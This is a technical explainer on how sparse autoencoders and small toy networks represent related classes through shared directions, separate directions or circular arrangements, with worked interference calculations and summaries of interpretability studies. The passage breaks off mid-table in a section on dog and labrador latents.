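# How sparse autoencoders represent several classes: shared directions, separate directions and circular arrangements

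## What a sparse autoencoder learns, and three ways for classes to share a representation

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites that activity as a sum of a few directions, drawn from the thousands or millions it has learned, and researchers interpret these directions as concepts. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reports one direction for Arabic script and another for base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. A class is a category of inputs that an observer distinguishes from others, such as Monday and Tuesday, or cat and dog. The representation is less clear when classes are related. Two classes may share one learned direction, have separate directions, or lie at different points on a circle in a plane, and a second training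 run on the same data may produce a different arrangement.

### Directions, superposition and interference

For every token (a word or part of a word) in a text, each layer of a language model produces a list of numbers called the activation vector. This vector can be pictured as an arrow in a space with one dimension per number, so the layer that Bricken and colleagues studied has 512 dimensions. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, whether or not anyone has found it. Much work in the field assumes that each feature has a direction in this space. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) write this assumption as a sum. If features with directions W₁, W₂, … have the values f₁, f₂, …, the activation vector is f₁W₁ + f₂W₂ + …. They say that this is a substantive claim about networks, and that they are not fully confident in any definition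 of "feature".

To read out a feature, we take the dot product of the activation vector and the feature's direction. If all directions are at right angles to each other, every readout is exact, but a 512-dimensional space has room for only 512 such directions. Superposition means representing more features than there are dimensions, so their directions cannot all be at right angles. This causes interference, meaning that an active feature changes the readout of any other feature whose direction is not at right angles to its own. For directions of length 1, the size of this change is the cosine similarity, which is the cosine of the angle between the two directions. It is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions.

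Seven classes, the days of the week, can be represented in only two dimensions by spacing their directions equally around a circle, so that neighbours are 360/7 ≈ 51.4 degrees apart. Each day's direction then has a cosine of 0.62 with the two nearest days, −0.22 with the next two and −0.90 with the two farthest. The table gives the seven readouts for an input that contains Monday alone and for one that contains both Monday and Thursday.

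| Input | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 0.62 |
| Monday and Thursday | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.10 | −0.28 | −0.45 | −0.28 |

When only Monday is active, the wrong readouts are easy to correct. A ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero, removes four of the six, which is why Elhage and colleagues call negative interference harmless when only one feature is active. To remove the remaining 0.62 on Tuesday and Sunday, the network can lengthen the seven vectors from 1 to 1.63 and subtract 1.66 from each readout before the ReLU. Monday then comes out at 1 and every other day at 0. No such correction works for the lower row, where Monday and Thursday are both active. Their vectors point in nearly opposite directions and almost cancel, so the two highest readouts are for days that are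 not active. With the lengthened vectors, subtracting 1.66 and applying the ReLU gives zero for all seven days.

So the arrangement works as long as the classes rarely occur together, which is what "sparse" means when applied to features. Weekdays meet this condition fairly well, since a token seldom names two of them. Elhage and colleagues found regular figures such as pentagons in small trained networks. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) found the weekdays in order around a circle in two language models, GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. Researchers disagree about whether the positions between the days carry meaning in the model. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) argues that the days form seven discrete spokes rather than a continuous ring. The example here requires only the seven spokes.

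### Encoder, decoder and loss

If activation vectors are sparse sums of unknown directions, it should be possible to work backwards from a large collection of them to the directions. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) points out that this is an old problem, sparse dictionary learning. A sparse autoencoder tackles it in two steps, an encoder and a decoder:

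z = σ(Wx + b)

x̂ = c + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Here x is the activation vector, x̂ is its reconstruction, and W, b and c are learned parameters. Each of the m entries of z is the activation of one latent, a learned unit of the autoencoder. Latent i has a decoder vector dᵢ, the direction it adds to the reconstruction when active, and the decoder vectors together form the dictionary. The function σ makes most entries of z zero and the rest positive, so a latent can add its decoder vector but never subtract it. Bricken and colleagues mainly analysed a dictionary of 4,096 latents for 512-dimensional activations. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, used up to 16 million latents for GPT-4's activations.

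Training adjusts all these numbers to make a loss small:

‖x − x̂‖² + λS(z)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. S(z) grows as the code z becomes less sparse, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. The common variants differ in how they enforce sparsity.

- ReLU with an L1 penalty, the version of Bricken and colleagues, uses the ReLU as σ and the sum of all activations as S(z). The penalty falls on the size of activations as well as their number, so it shrinks them, and the decoder vectors must have a fixed length, because otherwise training could lower the penalty by making activations smaller and decoder vectors longer.
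- TopK, which Gao and colleagues used, keeps the k largest activations for each input, sets the rest to zero and needs no penalty.
- BatchTopK, from Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, keeps the n × k largest activations across a batch of n inputs, so that one input may use a single latent and another more than 80.
- JumpReLU, from Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, gives each latent a learned threshold, sets activations below it to zero, passes those above it unchanged, and penalises the number of active latents (the L0 penalty).

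None of these losses includes a term for concepts. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) stress that the objective rewards reconstruction and sparsity, not recovery of the true structure. Gao and colleagues describe an extreme case in which an autoencoder has unlimited latents and only one is active at a time. It could reconstruct everything perfectly by spreading its decoder vectors densely over the whole space, but its dictionary would reveal no structure.

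### What it can mean for two classes to share

"These two classes share a representation" can describe quite different dictionaries. The plainest is a single latent that is active for both. Suppose that the dictionary has a latent whose decoder vector lies halfway between Monday and Tuesday, 25.7 degrees from each, and another that lies on Thursday:

| Latent | Monday | Tuesday | Thursday |
|---|---|---|---|
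| Halfway between Monday and Tuesday | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Thursday | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The reconstruction is now the same for Monday and Tuesday, and it misses about 19 per cent of each vector's squared length. Bricken and colleagues saw something similar in their smallest dictionary, which had 512 latents. One latent seemed to be active on every token of a base64 string, letters and digits alike.

In the dictionary of 4,096 latents, three latents covered the same ground. One preferred letters, another digits, and the last responded to base64 strings that encode ordinary text. Bricken and colleagues also found that latents with similar meanings have decoder vectors at small angles to one another, and this is another thing that people mean by sharing: two latents, each with its own class, whose decoder vectors are nearly parallel. An invented example with a cosine of 0.9 between the decoder vectors:

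| Latent | Cat | Dog |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 0 |
| Dog | 0 | 1 |

The activations can be this clean even when the directions are so close because the encoder has its own weights. The cat latent writes along the cat direction, but it can read along whatever distinguishes cats from dogs. Both latents push the reconstruction in almost the same direction. Bricken and colleagues suggest that features end up close together in the network when they lead to similar predictions about the next token.

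Finally, two classes can have latents of their own and share only a subspace, that is, a plane or its higher-dimensional counterpart through the origin. This is the case of the seven weekdays when the dictionary has a latent for each:

| Latent | Monday | Tuesday | Thursday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Tuesday | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Thursday | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The pattern of activations is the same as for cat and dog, and only the decoder vectors differ. The vectors for Monday and Thursday have a cosine of −0.90, so a search for similar decoder vectors would never pair them directly. Checking whether the two vectors lie in one plane doesn't help either, because any two vectors do. That check is informative only when there are more classes than dimensions, as with seven days in two dimensions. Engels and colleagues instead link every pair of decoder vectors whose cosine exceeds a threshold,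 then group all the vectors connected by a chain of links. With a threshold below 0.62, Monday is connected to Thursday through Tuesday and Wednesday, and all seven days form one cluster.

Engels and colleagues argue that the sparsity penalty discourages an autoencoder from spanning a plane with just two decoder vectors, because both latents would have to be active at once. In the weekday example, covering the plane along its two axes takes four latents, one for each half-axis, because activations cannot be negative. If Monday lies on one half-axis, Tuesday needs activations of 0.62 and 0.78, which gives an L1 penalty of 1.40. The penalty would be 1.00 if Tuesday had its own latent. Monday's penalty is 1.00 either way. Using seven latents, one for each day, therefore lowers the penalty on the other six days but adds three latents to the dictionary.

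The four-latent solution also shows that classes can activate the same latent and still be told apart. Its Monday latent is active on Monday, Tuesday and Sunday, yet the activations of all four latents together identify the day exactly. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) distinguish the same two options for manifolds, which are curves or surfaces on which the representations of related values lie. A compact group of latents can span the whole manifold, or many latents can tile it, each active on one stretch. The autoencoders they examined mostly fell between the two, using more latents than necessary, some broad and some narrow.

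### Two geometries and two seeds

All three tables describe dictionaries. The network's own geometry is the arrangement of its activation vectors, which exists before anyone trains an autoencoder. The seven weekdays can lie on the same heptagon while one dictionary gives them seven latents, another gives them four, and a third merges Monday with Tuesday. So a merged latent doesn't prove that the network confuses the two days. The difference between them may be in the part of the activation vector that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct, or another latent may represent it. Likewise, two latents don't prove that the network has two separate mechanisms. Bhalla and colleagues note that an autoencoder that reconstructs well must preserve the network's geometry in its latent activations taken together, but good reconstruction doesn't determine how the autoencoder divides that geometry among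 individual latents.

The network and the autoencoder each have a seed, the number that fixes the random choices of a training run, most importantly the initial weights. Training the network with a different seed can put the heptagon in a different plane. This need not change the network's behaviour. As Elhage and colleagues explain for word embeddings, applying a linear transformation to the vectors and undoing it in the weights that follow gives a model that behaves identically but has different directions. Angles between decoder vectors from two separately trained networks therefore mean little, so one has to compare what the latents respond to instead.

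Bricken and colleagues did this with two transformers (the type of network behind current language models) that differed only in their seeds, each with its own autoencoder. They matched each latent in one dictionary to the latent in the other whose activations over the same text correlated with it most. The median correlation was 0.72, against 0.46 for the networks' neurons. The dictionaries therefore agree a good deal, but the reason for the remaining disagreement can't be determined from this comparison. They note that a poor match may occur because one network learned other features or because one dictionary divided the same features differently.

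Separating the two causes requires keeping the network fixed. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on activations from the same layer of GPT-2, changing only the autoencoder's seed. Their decoder vectors can therefore be compared directly, and differences between them cannot come from the network. Many latents reappeared in nearly every run. A smaller group reappeared in almost none, but these unstable latents lay in much the same subspace across runs.

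### Labels for single latents

Most people encounter a sparse autoencoder through the labels given to its latents, and these can mislead. In the usual procedure, which Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) describe in *Position*, a language model receives texts that strongly activate a latent and texts that don't, and names the concept that the first group shares. This assumes that there is one such concept. If the latent between Monday and Tuesday responded slightly more to Monday, the top examples would all be Mondays and the label would be "Monday". The Monday latent of the four-latent dictionary would get the same label, although it is a coordinate that Tuesday and Sunday also activate, at 0.62. Labels can also be too broad. Gao and colleagues describe a unit that responded to the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An explanation that covered every "stop" still scored well, because the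 score depended mostly on how many of the unit's activations the explanation caught.

An inactive latent is just as easy to misread. Lamsiyah and colleagues warn that it does not necessarily mean the information is absent, since another latent may carry it. They treat a latent's label as a hypothesis to test on inputs that should not activate the latent but plausibly could. For a latent labelled "Monday", the obvious inputs to try are mentions of Tuesday and Sunday.

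## Small networks with known features: how classes are arranged when dimensions run short

A latent's label is hard to check because nobody has a list of the features that a language model represents. Researchers have therefore trained networks small enough that they could choose the features and read each feature's direction from the weights. These experiments don't use a sparse autoencoder, so any shared directions come from the network itself.

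### The bottleneck model

Elhage and colleagues built the standard example. Its input x has n entries, one per feature. Each entry is zero with probability S and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1, independently of the rest. The network compresses x into m numbers and then reconstructs all n entries:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column i of W, written Wᵢ, is the direction of feature i in the m-dimensional middle layer, and the same column reads the feature out again. Training minimises the squared error, with a weight Iᵢ for the importance of each feature:

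L = Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

In one experiment, a network had to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were always active, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. At a sparsity of 80 per cent, it kept four features, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it kept all five, arranged in a pentagon.

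The arithmetic is easiest with two equally important features and one dimension. Let p = 1 − S be the probability that a feature is active. The network can represent the first feature perfectly and always output the average value of the second, for an expected loss of p/3 − p²/4. Or it can represent both as an antipodal pair, with W = [1, −1] and b = 0. The reconstruction is exact unless both features are active, in which case each readout is wrong by the smaller of the two values, so the expected loss is p²/3. The pair has the lower loss when p is below 4/7. At p = 0.05 its loss is 0.0008, compared with 0.016 for representing only the first feature. Elhage and colleagues trained networks over a range of sparsities and importances and found that the switch between solutions was abrupt, as expected when two loss curves cross.

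With many features, inputs with a single active feature dominate the loss once the features are sparse enough. For an active feature of value 1, that part of the loss is

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ReLU(‖Wᵢ‖² + bᵢ))² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ ReLU(Wⱼ·Wᵢ + bⱼ)²

The first sum shrinks as the network represents more features, and the second measures interference. If the biases are zero, the ReLU removes the interference between any two directions at least 90 degrees apart. In m dimensions, at most 2m directions can all be that far from each other, and only m antipodal pairs at right angles to one another reach this number. This helps explain why Elhage and colleagues found antipodal pairs over a wide range of sparsities.

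Packing in more features than that causes positive interference. Neighbouring features in a pentagon have a cosine similarity of 0.31, and the network needs a negative bias to remove the interference. The bias also cuts off weak activations. If it cancels the interference completely, any feature with a value below 0.31 is output as zero. In the heptagon of weekdays from the previous section, the cut-off is 0.62.

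### Fractions of a dimension

To measure how much room each feature gets, Elhage and colleagues defined its dimensionality:

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ(Ŵᵢ·Wⱼ)²

Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ scaled to length 1, and the sum in the denominator includes feature i itself. A feature at right angles to all others has a dimensionality of 1. In an antipodal pair, each feature has 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 400 equally important, independent features and 30 dimensions, and the dimensionalities clustered at a few fractions, each belonging to a regular figure:

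| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Dimensionality of each feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Antipodal pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism (a cube with one face twisted by 45 degrees) | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

The 400 features form small groups rather than spreading evenly over the whole space. Each group has a subspace at right angles to those of the other groups, so features in different groups do not interfere. Elhage and colleagues suggest that this is an advantage, because interference from many features at once would be very damaging.

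The table contains no large rings. Elhage and colleagues note that their networks do not arrange even six independent features as a hexagon. Sparsity and a shortage of dimensions therefore do not fully explain why seven weekdays or twelve months lie on one circle.

*Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why the dimensionalities are such simple fractions. Its main tool is the frame operator F = WWᵀ, an m × m matrix that stays the same when the features are renumbered. The eigenspaces of F are subspaces in which it multiplies every vector by a fixed number, the eigenvalue. In the paper's example, five features share three dimensions. "Rock", "paper" and "scissors" form a triangle in a plane, and "heads" and "tails" form an antipodal pair on the axis perpendicular to it. F has the eigenvalue 3/2 on the plane and 2 on the axis, and the reciprocals, 2/3 and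 1/2, are the dimensionalities in the table. More generally, if p features of length 1 spread evenly over a d-dimensional subspace of their own, the eigenvalue is p/d and each feature has dimensionality d/p. The paper reports a proof that features in the toy model must each settle into a single eigenspace in this way once they use up the available capacity.

Neither the dimensionality nor the frame operator F shows which features are neighbours, though, so they cannot establish whether classes share a direction. For example, six features of length 1 could point to the corners of a regular hexagon, or they could lie along the three directions of a triangle, two on each. In both cases every feature has dimensionality 1/3 and F is three times the identity, but the triangle merges the six classes into three, while the hexagon keeps them separate. The difference appears only in the individual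 cosines, which are 0.5 between neighbours on the hexagon and 1 between merged features.

Ivanov and colleagues also distinguish two reasons for sharing a subspace. Marine biology and abstract algebra might share dimensions merely because they almost never come up together ("incidental interference"). The days of the week might share a plane because the network represents how the days relate to each other ("structural interference"). But three unrelated sparse features form the same triangle as rock, paper and scissors, so we can't tell from the angles alone which reason applies.

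### Correlated features: apart, side by side or merged

Real features are rarely independent. Fur, ears and eyes tend to appear in the same image, and other features exclude each other. Elhage and colleagues modeled the first case with sets of features that are always active together, though with independent values, and the second with sets in which only one feature can be active at a time.

Two features that always occurred together were represented at right angles when there were enough dimensions. Similarly, in a larger network with two sets of ten such features and ten dimensions, the directions within each set were nearly orthogonal, and interference occurred between the sets. With three correlated pairs in two dimensions, the network could not keep every pair at right angles without other drawbacks, and the features formed a hexagon with the two features of each pair next to each other.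 Mutually exclusive features took opposite directions, where the ReLU removes their interference.

The three correlated pairs could also merge. When each pair was active on at most about 5 per cent of inputs, all six directions stayed distinct. Between roughly 5 and 15 per cent, the two features in one pair shared a single direction, and from about 25 per cent this happened in all three pairs. For a merged pair with values a and b, the network represents (a + b)/√2 and drops (a − b)/√2. Principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions along which data vary most, would do the same. Because the network itself merges the two features, its middle layer contains only their sum, and no autoencoder trained on that layer could recover them separately.

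### When interference helps

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* that interference can help when features are correlated, unlike in the cases above, where it is harmful. For example, a passage that contains "December" is more likely to contain "Christmas", so a readout of "Christmas" that rises a little with "December" is more accurate on average. They call this constructive interference.

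The simplest experiment by Prieto and colleagues has twelve features, one for each month. To make an input, a program picks a month, shifts its position on the calendar by a small random amount, and switches each feature on with a probability that falls with distance from that position. January therefore often occurs with December and February but rarely with July. They trained the bottleneck model on these inputs with different numbers of dimensions m, and trained a version without the ReLU for comparison.

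| Dimensions | Network with ReLU |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 6 | Circular arrangement, as in the network without ReLU |
| 6 to 10 | Antipodal pairs |
| 12 | Every feature at right angles to the others |

Six dimensions are just enough to hold twelve features in antipodal pairs, and at that point the pairs replace the circle. Each pair combines features that rarely occur together, which is consistent with what Elhage and colleagues found for mutually exclusive features. With twelve dimensions, the features no longer need to share dimensions, and the weights no longer reflect the calendar structure that is still in the data.

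If the twelve month directions are spaced evenly around a circle in two dimensions, each with a squared length of 1/6, then the dot product of any two is one sixth of the cosine of the angle between them. When the months' values, measured from their averages, follow a cosine wave around the year, high in one season and low in the opposite one, every readout is exactly right. Only a sixth of each readout comes from the month itself, and the rest comes from the other eleven. But a feature that occurs alone reads out at just a sixth of its value.

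The circle also needs smaller weights. Filtering interference with a ReLU requires directions of length about 1, so the squared weights add up to about d for d features. The solution that relies on correlations is a projection onto m dimensions, for which the squared weights add up to exactly m. For twelve months in two dimensions, the total is about 12 with ReLU filtering and 2 with the projection. Weight decay, a common training setting that penalises large weights, therefore favours the projection, particularly when m is much smaller than d. The smaller weights are only worthwhile if the data vary mostly along m directions or fewer, because otherwise the projection loses too much information.

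This condition also explains why correlated features merged in Elhage and colleagues' experiment but formed a circle here. Prieto and colleagues point out that with three independent pairs, all the principal components carry a good deal of the variation, and compressing the data puts both features in a pair on the same point. With a cyclic pattern, two components carry most of the variation the twelve features share, and the twelve points remain distinct in those two components.

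### Months and other words from real text

Prieto and colleagues then replaced the artificial months with words from Wikipedia. They took the 10,000 most frequent words after removing common function words, and recorded which of these occurred in each block of 20 lines or paragraphs. A bottleneck network with a ReLU learned to reconstruct these lists. They call the setting Bag-of-Words Superposition.

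In a network with 1,000 dimensions, the twelve month directions formed a circle in calendar order when projected onto their two main components. PCA applied directly to the month entries of the data gave the same circle, which suggests that it comes from co-occurrence in the text. "Christmas" and "summer" pointed towards the months they occur with. To check that the months did not depend on the ReLU, Prieto and colleagues trained a purely linear readout, which explained 98 per cent of the variation in the month entries. The months also rise and fall along a third component, so the circle is only part of the arrangement. On a second collection of web text, the days of the week also formed a circle.

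"Occurring together" has a different meaning here than in the previous section's weekday example. A single token rarely names two days, but a passage often does. If the days were related only by excluding each other equally, every pair would have the same correlation, and there would be no reason for Tuesday to fall between Monday and Wednesday. The order can come from passages that mention adjacent days or months together, so a network will show it only if it represents something about the passage as well as the current word.

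Constructive interference and filtering can both affect the same word. When "Christmas" appeared on its own, its readout was only 0.2 instead of 1. In 81 per cent of the validation passages that contained it, other words such as "December" improved the readout. When those words appeared without "Christmas", a negative bias and the ReLU kept the readout at zero. The network barely reconstructed the rarer word "Beatles" in isolation, but in context it explained more than half of the word's variation.

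Adding dimensions weakens these arrangements, but at different sizes for different words. Related words formed clear clusters at 200 dimensions and less clear ones at 800, though Prieto and colleagues restored the clear clusters at 800 by adding weight decay. The months became nearly orthogonal at a size where the first ten Roman numerals still lay in order. Even words that the network represented poorly, with less than 30 per cent of their variation explained, sat among related words, because the network had captured what they share with their neighbours and little else.

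### Circles without correlations

Some circles do not come from co-occurrence. Prieto and colleagues trained a network on addition modulo 113, which works like a clock with 113 hours. Each pair of numbers appeared exactly once in the dataset, so no two numbers were correlated, but they still formed circles. They explain this by distinguishing two kinds of feature. A presence-coding feature indicates whether something is there, such as the word "March", and a linear classifier can detect it. A value-coding feature is a quantity that a linear readout can recover, such as a coordinate or the sine of an angle. If a network represents the sine and cosine of an angle because it uses them to add, plotting one against the other gives a circle, even if each has its own dimension and there is no superposition.

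A second task, based on a map, gave the same result. The network learned to predict which of eight compass directions leads from one American city to another. A linear readout trained on some of the cities then predicted the coordinates of the others, explaining 98 per cent of the variation. Prieto and colleagues also tested whether the networks used these values. When they kept only the value-coding directions, removing more than 90 per cent of the dimensions, accuracy fell from 98 to 93 per cent on the map task and from 100 to 94 per cent on addition. When they removed only those directions, accuracy fell to 22 per cent on the map task and 3 per cent on addition.

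The two kinds of circle suggest different ideal dictionaries for a sparse autoencoder later trained on such a network, though both could look like the same twelve points on a circle. With presence coding, each of the twelve months is a feature, and the natural result would be one latent per month. Value coding uses only two features, and each month is a combination of their values, as in the previous section's four-latent dictionary, which covered a plane along its two axes.

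### The same classes in networks with different seeds

When features are independent and equally common, exchanging two of them leaves the loss unchanged. There are 60 ways to arrange six classes around a regular hexagon, not counting rotations and reflections, and all give the same loss. Which classes become neighbours then depends only on the random seed. If features are correlated, some arrangements have a lower loss than others.

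The clearest measurements come from *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026), which studies why slightly altered inputs can fool classifiers. They gave a small linear network several input values for each class and trained it to identify the class with the largest total. The middle layer had fewer dimensions than there were classes, so the class directions could not all be at right angles. For each setting, they trained ten networks with different seeds and compared all 45 pairs. They computed the cosines between the class directions within each network, then correlated the cosines of the two networks in each pair. Rotating a network doesn't change the correlation, and a correlation of 1 means that the classes have the same relations to one another in both networks.

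| Classes and dimensions | Independent inputs | Inputs linked in pairs | Cyclic correlations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 in 2 | 0.18 | 0.47 | 0.92 |
| 30 in 10 | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.88 |
| 90 in 30 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.80 |

In the middle condition, each class had a partner whose inputs became active at the same time. Partners ended up at right angles in every network, but the seed still determined the rest of the arrangement. This probably explains why the figure drops for larger networks, since partners make up 3 of the 15 pairs with six classes but only 45 of the 4,005 pairs with ninety. With cyclic correlations, where each class tends to be active with its neighbours in the cycle, the data fixed the order of all the classes and the seed had little effect.

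Stevinson and colleagues say the effect arises because classes that are often active together take directions that limit their interference. Prieto and colleagues, a group of five that includes all four authors of the other paper, emphasize helpful interference. The networks in one paper choose the largest total and those in the other reconstruct every value, so each explanation may be right for its own task. In both cases, the repeatable order comes from the correlations.

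The same comparison can be made in image classifiers, where the last layer has one known direction per class. Stevinson and colleagues inserted a narrow layer before this last layer and trained five vision transformers (transformers whose tokens are image patches) for each width of the narrow layer. The table shows the agreement between seeds for three standard image collections, again measured as a correlation between cosines.

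| Dimensions per class | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Tiny ImageNet (200 classes) | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

The networks' class arrangements agree closely throughout. Agreement rises as the layer narrows only for CIFAR-10, so a narrow layer doesn't explain the agreement in general. Each image in these datasets has only one class, so the classes can't be correlated as the toy inputs were. Stevinson and colleagues attribute the agreement to visual similarity, because classes that look alike, such as cat and dog, are hard for all the networks to separate and end up close together.

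In a further experiment that supports this, they fine-tuned a vision transformer, pretrained on millions of images, on CIFAR-10 and added the same narrow layer. Accuracy was close to 100 per cent, so the network rarely confused one class with another. The ten classes were now about equally spaced, and their order varied randomly between initialisations. A network that is better at its task can therefore have a class arrangement that depends more on the seed.

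### Sharing that more training removes

Classes may also seem to share directions because training stopped too early. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026), an audit by an independent researcher, repeated the experiments with the bottleneck model and included a control with 20 features in 20 dimensions, where no feature needs to share. Yet after 1,500 training steps, about 8 per cent of the features counted as superposed at 95 per cent sparsity, and about 82 per cent at 99 per cent sparsity. After 8,000 steps, every feature had its own dimension and the loss was close to zero. At 99 per cent sparsity, a feature is active in only one input out of a hundred, so the network has few chances to learn how to represent it and needs more training steps.

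The size of the effect is less certain than its direction, because Bal's formula for dimensionality differs from the original. It does not scale Wᵢ to length 1 in the denominator, so a feature at right angles to all others scores 1/‖Wᵢ‖² instead of 1. A vector that is merely too long would then count as superposed, which may account for part of the 82 per cent. The omission also affects the audit's finding of a supposedly distinct regime of "diffuse sharing". With 160 features in 20 dimensions, each feature scored about 0.08, below the audit's threshold of 0.1 for superposition. Because the squared lengths averaged 1.40, the original definition gives about 0.11, near the 0.125 expected if the features shared the dimensions evenly, so this is ordinary superposition with many features in one group.

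In a large network, two rare classes may have overlapping directions because the network has too few dimensions, because the classes are related, or because the network has seen too few examples to separate them. In a toy network, one can train for longer and see whether the overlap goes away.

### From toy networks to language models

These experiments show that networks can produce separate directions, a merged direction or a ring, and they identify conditions that lead to one or another. They don't show how often those conditions hold in language models. Elhage and colleagues call it "very unclear" what carries over to real networks, and they suspect that the regular geometric shapes are at least partly specific to their model.

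Some of the figures come from selected training runs, which is one reason for caution. Training has difficulty moving a network from one arrangement to another, so in the two-dimensional experiments with unequal features, each network was trained several times and the version with the lowest loss was kept. Six features in three dimensions, in two correlated sets of three, could follow different paths during training depending on where they started. Developers usually train a large language model once, so there is no reason to expect the best arrangement everywhere in it, and some of its shared directions may be left over from early training.

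The toy models also read each feature along the same direction in which they write it, so the angle between two features directly measures their interference. A language model can write along one direction and read along another, and Prieto and colleagues leave networks of that kind to future work. They also tested a two-layer transformer, which is closer to a language model, and the months again formed a circle. But its task was to list all the words that had appeared so far in a text, which is much closer to reconstructing a bag of words than to predicting the next word.

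Both explanations of a circle are plausible for weekdays and months in a language model. The words co-occur in a cyclic pattern in ordinary text, and a model that has to work out which day comes three days after Friday could use the sine and cosine of an angle. Prieto and colleagues could tell the two explanations apart in the toy networks because they had made the data and knew whether it contained correlations. Finding a circle in a language model trained on ordinary text is not enough to decide between them.

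## Theory: when the training objective gives two classes one latent or two

The loss determines how a sparse autoencoder divides the network's geometry among its latents, and for a few simple geometries we can work out by hand which dictionary minimizes it. The weekday, fur-and-whiskers and labrador examples below are original calculations from the loss formula, not results from the literature. They ignore the bias and allow any activations, so they describe the best possible dictionary, which training may not find.

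### Exclusive classes and a shortage of latents

Suppose Monday and Tuesday are equally frequent, never occur on the same token, and have directions of length 1 at an angle θ below 90 degrees. The reconstruction is exact if each has its own latent. If they share one, the best decoder vector lies halfway between the two directions, and the squared reconstruction error is sin²(θ/2) on every Monday or Tuesday token.

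A second latent therefore lowers the average squared error by p·sin²(θ/2), where p is the combined frequency of the two days. But the autoencoder could use that latent for something else. If the best feature without a latent also has length 1 and occurs with frequency q, representing it lowers the error by q. When the sparsity penalty is negligible, a second latent for the two days is worthwhile only if

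p·sin²(θ/2) > q

| Cosine between the classes | Angle | sin²(θ/2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 25.8° | 0.05 |
| 0.62 | 51.4° | 0.19 |
| 0.50 | 60° | 0.25 |
| 0.00 | 90° | 0.50 |

If the directions for Monday and Tuesday are 51.4 degrees apart and 0.2 per cent of tokens name one of the two days, a second latent for the pair is less useful than a latent for any unrepresented feature that occurs on more than 0.038 per cent of tokens. When two classes are more than 90 degrees apart, the best single latent represents one class and drops the other.

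Unequal frequencies make merging more likely. If the Monday and Tuesday directions are 60 degrees apart and Monday is nine times as common, the factor falls from 0.25 to 0.07. The shared decoder vector then lies within 3 degrees of the Monday direction, so a rare class can share a latent with a similar, more common class and barely change the latent's decoder vector.

Exclusive classes share a latent because the dictionary has too few latents, and an L1 penalty gives no further reason to merge them. Take an input of length 1, a latent whose decoder vector has cosine similarity v with it, and a penalty weight λ. The best activation is v − λ/2, which gives a loss of 1 − (v − λ/2)². This loss is lowest when v = 1, meaning the latent points exactly at the input, for any penalty weak enough to let the latent activate at all.

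### Features that always occur together

Merging co-occurring features, by contrast, makes the code sparser. Suppose that fur and whiskers always appear together in a set of images, both with strength 1, and that the network represents them as directions at right angles. With separate latents, both activations are 1, so the L1 penalty is 2 and two latents are active. A single latent pointing halfway between the two directions reconstructs the same vector exactly with an activation of √2. This reduces the L1 penalty to about 1.41 and the number of active latents to 1.

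Every common variant of the autoencoder favours merging the two latents into one. Merging reduces an L1 penalty by 29 per cent and an L0 penalty by half. With TopK, it frees one of the k active latents for another feature. Merging also frees a latent in the dictionary.

The reconstruction stays exact only if the two strengths rise and fall together. If they vary independently between 0 and 1, the merged latent loses the difference between them, which makes up an eighth of the average squared length. Merging then helps only if the penalty is strong enough to outweigh this error. Here the network still represents both features and the autoencoder combines them, whereas in the toy networks with correlated pairs, the network itself had discarded the difference.

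Features that only sometimes occur together can instead lead to an extra latent. If "blue" and "circle" each have a latent, adding a third for "blue circle" lowers the L1 penalty on every blue circle from 2 to 1.41. In 2024, Demian Till used similar reasoning to argue that a large enough autoencoder should represent combinations of features rather than the features themselves.

### A specific class inside a general one

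Every labrador is a dog, but most dogs are not labradors. Suppose that the network represents "dog" and "labrador" as two directions at right angles, so that a labrador produces the sum of both and any other dog produces the "dog" direction alone. The obvious dictionary has one latent for each direction. But the autoencoder can save activity by pointing the labrador latent at the sum and keeping the dog latent silent on labradors:

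| Input and dictionary | Dog latent | Labrador latent | L1 cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labrador, obvious dictionary | 1 | 1 | 2 |
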